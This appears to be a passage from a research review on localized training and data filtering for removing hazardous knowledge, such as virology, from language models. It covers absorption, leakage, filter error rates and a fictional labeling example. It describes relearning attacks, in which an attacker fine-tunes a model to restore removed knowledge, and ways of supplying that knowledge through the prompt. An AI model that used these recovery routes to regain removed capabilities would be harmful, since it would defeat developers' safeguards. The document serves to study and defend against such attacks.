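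### LoRA and MLP adapters

The form of the forget region also affects whether absorption is possible. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix *W* by adding the product of two thin matrices. With two adapters, the layer uses

*W* + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters localized behavior less well than MLP adapters, which have their own hidden units. To explain this, they consider a limiting case in which each adapter is an unrestricted matrix, so the layer uses *W* + Δ₁ + Δ₂. The output depends only on the sum, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to Δ₁ and Δ₂. The retain adapter therefore gets half of the update from every unflagged attempt, whatever either adapter has already learned. This rules out absorption in the narrow sense but not inoculation. Real LoRA adapters are more restricted, but Ward and colleagues expect a weaker form of the effect to build up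 during training.

In an MLP adapter, the update to a hidden unit's output weights is proportional to the unit's activation. Suppose a hack produces an activation of 2 in a forget adapter unit and 0.2 in a retain adapter unit. The forget unit's output weights change ten times as much. The activation then multiplies those weights again, so the forget unit's contribution to the output changes 100 times as much, and the retain unit accounts for only about 1 percent of the total change. A few well-trained units could therefore account for most of an update.

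Roland and colleagues found almost no difference between LoRA and MLP modules when they trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch. This counts slightly against the argument, because the core and a LoRA module attached to it often learned from the same texts. But every text in that comparison had a label, and the difference should matter most when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues did not test LoRA modules in that case.

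LoRA may also allow knowledge to move after training has localized it. *Action Shaping* (2026) uses "absorption" to mean that the main network takes over what an added branch has learned, which is almost the opposite of its meaning here. In a small simulated policy, this happened only when the gradients were noisy and the main network could reproduce the branch exactly. A matrix can always reproduce a LoRA adapter attached to it, so LoRA meets the second condition. If this also happens in localized training, knowledge could drift from a LoRA forget region into shared weights that are still being trained. GRAFT avoids part of this risk by freezing the original model.

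### Damage and dependence

Damage from the deletion itself is a fourth possible explanation, and it accounts for some of the results on children's stories. Cloud and colleagues found that, with complete labels, their ablated models had a higher loss on forget stories after retraining than models treated with RMU, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for the ablated models' generally worse performance.

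Damage is a less convincing explanation for GRAFT, because the ablated models usually performed better on the intended tasks than the original model. The damage explanation also doesn't fit the result of a test by Roland and colleagues, who gradually raised the weight of a deleted module from zero to one in a model trained with complete labels. Performance on the module's subject returned to the level of an ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed the same.

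In the Wikipedia experiment, relearning tests provide evidence on both sides. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until each matched the biology loss of an unfiltered model. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after weak filtering, and 350 after strict filtering or SGTM. If SGTM had only damaged the model's access to its biology knowledge, the model should have recovered that knowledge much sooner.

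However, Shilov and colleagues also compared SGTM with an earlier checkpoint of a weakly filtered model, whose loss on other subjects was as high as SGTM's. In the later stages of retraining, the two had about the same biology loss, even though the weakly filtered model had learned whatever biology the unlabeled articles taught. SGTM's small lead in the first comparison may therefore reflect its worse overall performance rather than absorption.

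Alternatively, the shared region may learn the concept, but in a form that works only with the forget region. Riché and colleagues suggest that this happens with their method, and that whatever the second adapter still learns about the unwanted trait builds on the frozen adapter and becomes useless without it. In the virology example, the shared region might store details about particular viruses that rely on the forget region's features for viruses in general. Ablation would then make those details unusable without deleting them. An attacker who retrained the model on basic virology might recover the details too, so the developer would want a relearning test that retrains the model on basic texts and then checks for details those texts don't contain.

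### An experiment to separate the explanations

The Spanish experiment would be a good starting point for separating these explanations. Its data are fixed, which rules out preempting exploration, and its models are small enough to train many times. A researcher could remove the labels from 20 percent of the Spanish stories and vary only how training treats those stories:

| Forget region on unlabeled Spanish | Leakage if inoculation explains the results | Leakage if absorption explains them |
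|---|---|---|
| On and learning, as in SGTM | low | low |
| On but frozen | low | higher |
| On and learning, with updates scaled up to their size in an unrouted model | higher | low |
| Off | high | high |

In the frozen version, the forget region would still learn from labeled stories, so unlike the frozen adapter in the comparison with GRAFT, it would keep improving. It would need some extra labeled Spanish to make up for the unlabeled stories it can't learn from. If leakage rises in both of the middle versions, inoculation and absorption both contribute.

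The researcher could also replace gradient norms with a more direct measurement. At regular intervals during training, they would copy the model and apply only the shared region's part of an update computed on unlabeled stories. Then they would ablate the copy's forget region and measure how its loss on other Spanish text had changed. This method captures the direction of an update as well as its size, and the researcher can use it before the forget region has specialized.

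To check for damage, the researcher could add a third language, such as German, to the training data as retain data. If ablation raised the loss on German as much as on Spanish, damage would be the likely explanation. Finally, the researcher could repeat the experiment with labels missing from every Spanish story that contains dialogue, instead of from a random 20 percent. Inoculation might still work because the forget region would have learned most of the vocabulary, but absorption might be weaker if dialogue depends on features that did not form during training on the labeled stories.

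## Removing dangerous knowledge whose boundary is poorly specified

In the Spanish experiment, the researchers knew the right label for every story and chose which labels to withhold. A developer who wants to remove dangerous virology knowledge from a model doesn't have the right label for every text, and even an expert would struggle to label many of them.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Some dangerous knowledge is scattered through texts about other things. A farming manual, a court judgment or a memoir may contain one paragraph on how a virus spreads, and models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English web pages with only occasional bits of French, yet its developers could still get it to produce basic French.

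Dangerous knowledge also overlaps with useful science. Roland and colleagues note that making a vaccine and making a biological weapon require some of the same knowledge. The same page can serve either purpose, so labeling the page can't separate the harmful use from the useful one.

A model may also be able to rebuild what the developer removed. Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps, nine of which are routine laboratory methods. Removing every text that describes the whole procedure leaves the nine routine steps in the model, and a user who finds the tenth elsewhere has the complete procedure. Removing the routine methods too would make the model much less useful to biologists.

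O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. This explanation is plausible for the tenth step but much less so for the other nine.

### Filter error rates and current practice

Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's classifier catches 98 percent of hazardous documents and that 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. For every 100 hazardous documents, it therefore misses 2 and flags about 125 harmless ones.

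The share of flagged documents that are hazardous depends on how common the subject is. A classifier might catch 98 percent of hazardous documents and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones. If one document in 100 is hazardous, about half of the documents it flags are hazardous. If only one in 1,000 is, the share drops to 9 percent. The most dangerous subjects are probably rare, so a strict filter for them would discard a lot of harmless text.

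Discarding harmless text may do little harm to the model, though. For the main stage of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues used the keyword blocklist alone, without a classifier to review the flagged documents, and removed 8.4 percent of all documents. They saw no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, citing 2024 and 2025 documents from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others. Whether localized training would help a developer that already filters its data depends on how many hazardous texts the filter misses and what kinds they are.

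### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered tokens instead of documents. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

To create the labels, they started with an existing language model and a tool that splits its activations into features, each with a short description. They picked 600 features that concern medicine and labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated any of these features, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This way, the whole phrase "insert the catheter" can count as medical, not just the last word. Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the full corpus.

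They tested two ways of filtering the medical tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them, which is equivalent to localized training with an empty forget region. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the model matched an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Token filtering also harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did at the same medical loss. The 7,000 figure is uncertain because it required extrapolating beyond the ordinary models, which spanned at most a thousandfold range of compute.

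Both figures are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In these experiments the training text grew in proportion to the model, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. A 30th of the compute therefore corresponds to an ordinary model with about 330 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by the square root of 30). The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters still predicted medical text about as well as that smaller model. For token removal, the equivalent is an ordinary model with about 20 million parameters.

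Filtering was very sensitive to labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, the first few errors did the most harm. A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more of the text. Large models can still learn the other subjects from what is left, but performance falls somewhat on everything.

Poor training labels also harmed token classifiers less than document classifiers. Rathi and Radford trained a large classifier on labels from a much smaller one. The large classifier became more accurate than the small one at classifying tokens, but less accurate at classifying whole documents.

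Token filtering solves part of the problem that localized training was meant to solve. A document filter has to keep or discard an entire magazine profile, while a token filter can remove just the sentences about how a virus enters a cell. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM only with filters that remove whole articles, so its narrow lead on Wikipedia might disappear in a comparison with token filtering. The two approaches can also be combined, since Cloud and colleagues already routed individual tokens. A fair test would give both methods the same token labels, remove some of those labels, and measure which model has less of the dangerous knowledge.

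### How long the removal lasts

In the relearning test on Wikipedia, the models trained with strict filtering or SGTM took 350 steps to relearn biology, seven times as many as the model treated with RMU. At about 260,000 biology tokens per step, that is roughly 92 million tokens, or two thirds of the biology in the training corpus. An attacker who has that much text on the subject has little need for the model's original knowledge.

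Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM's weaker overall performance can't be the only reason for its resistance. That seems right, although the weaker performance may explain the small lead over weak filtering.

Rathi and Radford found a smaller gap between document filtering and RMU. For their largest models, recovery after document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as after RMU. It took 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the subject, models and fine-tuning text were all different. Still, the results suggest that the durability of filtering depends a lot on how much the filter misses.

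O'Brien and colleagues admit that the 10,000 training steps their filtered models withstood are not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to be limited mainly by a lack of good training text. The public benchmark that supplied their biology papers, along with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect. That argument is weaker for scattered knowledge, because an attacker may find the missing pieces in ordinary publications.

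Roland and colleagues ran a shorter test on the stories sorted by topic. They fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 sequences per removed topic and compared the compute ratios before and after:

| Method | Removed topics, before | Removed topics, after | General stories, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LoRA weights added later | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
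| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions on forget data, lost nearly all of its effect. GRAM held up about as well as filtering. The LoRA version had the lowest ratios on the removed topics, but partly because it was weaker overall, as it also did worse on general stories. All the labels were present in this test.

### GRAM from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

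In the largest experiments on localized training from scratch, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training text with model size, from about 1 billion tokens to 99 billion, and the four special subjects together always equaled 1 percent of the general text. They compared versions that kept virology but lacked nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp.

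GRAM closely matched data filtering at every model size. For both methods, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge and so lose more when that subject is missing.

Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but the design of the test explains part of this. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject. That is more than a fifth of the amount of text on the subject in the smallest model's training data, but about 0.2 percent of the amount in the largest model's. A real attacker trying to restore the knowledge in a larger model would probably use more text.

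Results for the two largest sizes come from single runs. At one of these sizes, 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better than expected on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches. The old procedure had weakened the modules, so they had sampled the special subjects three or four times as often to compensate, and they kept that setting after the change made it unnecessary.

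These runs provide no evidence about absorption, because every text was correctly labeled. Roland and colleagues tested missing labels only at 400 million parameters, with half of the labels removed. The only evidence of how the effect of missing labels changes with model size comes from the Spanish experiments, where leakage fell as models grew, but the largest had 64 million parameters. A developer can be fairly confident that GRAM approximates good filtering in models of a few billion parameters, but not that it still tolerates missing labels at that size.

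Researchers disagree about whether missed texts become more harmful as models grow. Shilov and colleagues worry that they do, citing research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants texts in the training data. That research found that the number of texts needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of missed virology papers, a filter that misses 1 percent of them becomes less effective as the corpus grows, because it lets more papers through. Rathi and Radford, however, found that filtering became more effective as models grew, even with an imperfect classifier.

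Both could be right, because the compute ratio compares a filtered model with an ordinary one that is also improving, so it can fall while the filtered model's knowledge grows. If compute rises a hundredfold and the ratio falls from 0.1 to 0.01, an ordinary model needs ten times as much compute as before to match the filtered model's knowledge of the subject. The absolute level of knowledge matters more for safety. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse once models can learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses.

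### Memorized and corrupted data

Researchers have used related methods to remove individual training examples instead of whole subjects. Redirection for Erasing Memory (Schoepf et al., 2025) works on a model that has already trained on corrupted data. Shilov and colleagues describe it as moving the unwanted knowledge step by step into newly added neurons. They report that it still worked when only half of the harmful examples had been found, whereas data filtering fails in that case. This is encouraging because Cloud and colleagues couldn't adapt their own method to models that had already been trained.

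In *Memorization Sinks*, published the same year, Ghosal and colleagues direct what a model memorizes from specific examples during training to reserved parts of its MLP layers. This method closely resembles one of the looser versions of SGTM that did worse than both filters on Wikipedia biology, so a mask that suits memorized text may be too weak for a whole subject. Ghosal and colleagues' later method, which gives each source its own parameters, isolates many individual facts. Roland and colleagues point out that GRAM limits how much forget data can change the shared parameters, which they see as a possibly important difference.

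Labeling half of the unwanted examples helps with the rest to the extent that the examples share features. If every corrupted image has the same mark in one corner, neurons that respond to the mark on the labeled images will also respond to it on the unlabeled ones. If the examples are unrelated telephone numbers, knowing half of them reveals nothing about the rest.

Dangerous knowledge probably includes both widely shared information and isolated details. Virology texts share a vocabulary and many basic facts, which a forget region could learn from the labeled papers. But if a particular temperature or concentration occurs only in an unlabeled text, training on the labeled papers doesn't help the forget region learn it, and such details may be what makes a text dangerous. They could still become useless once the general features they depend on are removed, but nobody has tested this.

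### Is localized training worth its cost?

Supporters of localized training can argue that it tolerates missed labels and that one training run produces models with and without the knowledge. Only the tolerance for missed labels is hard to get in other ways. With complete labels, Roland and colleagues matched GRAM's removal by adding LoRA weights to a filtered model, although the LoRA weights combined badly. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training. They conclude that a developer could add the dual-use text back later at reasonable cost and give the resulting model only to trusted users.

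The second benefit grows with the number of versions. A developer who relies on filtering needs five training runs to offer five versions, while GRAM needs one, with at most 10 percent more active parameters in the MLP layers. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 on the stories, the compute ratio on general stories stayed around 0.88, and the ratio on removed topics rose only slightly, staying between 0.65 and 0.74. But they warn that GRAM would make production training considerably more complex, which developers may prefer to avoid.

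SGTM is less attractive to a developer who needs only the restricted model. On Wikipedia, it had a compute penalty of about 5 percent on general knowledge, while the filtered models did better than the ordinary one. Shilov and colleagues think the penalty may be justified where reliable removal matters more than efficiency. That seems reasonable for a subject like virology, provided that the filter misses enough to matter. If a token filter already catches nearly everything, SGTM offers too little benefit to justify the penalty.

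Entanglement is a more basic objection, and cheaper training wouldn't resolve it. Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the unwanted abilities overlap heavily with useful ones. The models in Jin's experiments lost at least 20 points on ordinary biology and health along with the hazardous knowledge. The usual reply is that vetted laboratories can use the full model. That helps their researchers but not a student or rural doctor without access, and the developer still has to decide how much medical knowledge to remove from the model everyone else uses.

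Most of the evidence also consists of loss measurements, which are only a proxy for what a model can do. Rathi and Radford gave their largest models multiple-choice medical exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on two of them, with little or no decline on other subjects. In free answers, one called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". At least for medicine, a large rise in loss did correspond to less usable knowledge. No such test exists for GRAM with half the labels missing, where the compute ratio on removed subjects was still 0.60, so we don't know whether that model would pass or fail an exam.

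A user can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a later stage of training that scrambles the model's activations when the subject comes up, prevented this. But no combination of defenses held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstracts. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness and recommend it as one of several layers of protection.

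Ignorance may still help in this situation. Rathi and Radford argue that a model without the background knowledge has to reason at length about the subject before it answers, which gives a monitor more text to inspect. The argument holds only if the developer can see the reasoning, so it doesn't apply to a model whose weights are public.

Roland and colleagues say they don't know how GRAM interacts with post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. If the developer ablates the modules before post-training, every version needs its own post-training. If the modules stay on during it, the shared region may come to depend on them again, or learn some of the targeted subject from the new data.

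Experiments with filtering offer some reassurance. O'Brien's filtered models regained no hazardous biology knowledge when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing more of the others. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. Filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer may find it hard to set different rules for two removed subjects. It is unknown whether ablation has the same effects, since an ablated model has trained on the removed subject and a filtered one hasn't.

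### A labeling decision for a fictional candy

In a harmless example, the makers of Moonglass, a fictional candy that stays perfectly clear for years, want a public model that can't explain how to make the candy but can still help cooks and food chemists. The model's developer can label a document as forget data, label it as certain retain data, or leave it unlabeled, as in SGTM.

Let *q* be the chance that a document teaches the recipe, and let the cost of losing one harmless document be 1. Suppose it is 20 times as bad for the shared region to learn fully from a document that does teach the recipe. Suppose also that leakage is 0.1 and that an unlabeled harmless document loses 5 percent of its value, because some of what it teaches ends up in the forget region. The expected costs are then

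labeled forget: 1 − *q*

unlabeled: 20 × 0.1 × *q* + 0.05 × (1 − *q*)

marked retain: 20 × *q*

| Document | *q* | Forget | Unlabeled | Retain | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop manual | 99% | 0.01 | 1.98 | 19.8 | forget |
| Candy makers' forum | 40% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 8.0 | forget |
| Review of a candy store | 10% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.0 | unlabeled |
| Cookbook | 2% | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.40 | unlabeled |
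| Tax guide | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | retain |

The developer should label documents above about 32 percent as forget data, label those below about 0.3 percent as retain data, and leave the rest unlabeled. Data filtering can only discard or keep a document, so a developer using it would do best to discard everything above about 5 percent, including the store review. Low leakage therefore also lets the developer keep more harmless documents. But if leakage is really 0.5, the threshold for a forget label falls to about 9 percent, and the review should be labeled as forget data too.

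The formula relies on *q*, which will be wrong if the classifier has a systematic gap. Suppose a confectioner's daughter describes the whole process of making moonglass in her memoirs without using the word "moonglass". A classifier trained on workshop manuals might give the book a score of 0.1 percent, the same as the tax guide. The rule would then mark it as retain data, and the shared region would learn the whole recipe. A low score is therefore not enough to mark a document as retain data. The retain class can be small, so the developer should choose it from sources unrelated to food, such as tax guides and railway timetables.

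Experts should spend their time on memoirs, letters and travel writing, where the classifier is least reliable. If they find and label a few plain-language descriptions of the process, the forget region may learn how such texts describe it. They should label only the relevant passages, so that the shared region can still learn from the rest of each text. They should also estimate which kind of text describes the process most often. GRAFT failed in one task after the researchers swapped which padding words its monitor could detect, so labels that cover only a rare kind of text may not be enough.

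A chapter on why sugar crystallizes is harder to label. It never mentions moonglass, but a good chemist could work out half the recipe from it. Labeling it as forget data would deprive every cook of the chemistry. If it is left unlabeled, the forget region may absorb some of the chemistry, and ablation would then damage what the model knows about jam and ice cream. Labeling it as retain data protects the chemistry but leaves a determined user able to work out half the recipe. The choice depends on how much the makers value their secret compared with everyone else's cooking, so a classifier score can't settle it.

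After training, the developer can test the ablated model on unlabeled passages from memoirs. A second test is to fine-tune the model on sugar chemistry alone and then ask for the recipe, to see whether general facts are enough to restore it. The developer should also paste a page of the workshop manual into the prompt. The model will probably be able to follow it, and if so, the developer still needs a safeguard that checks user input.
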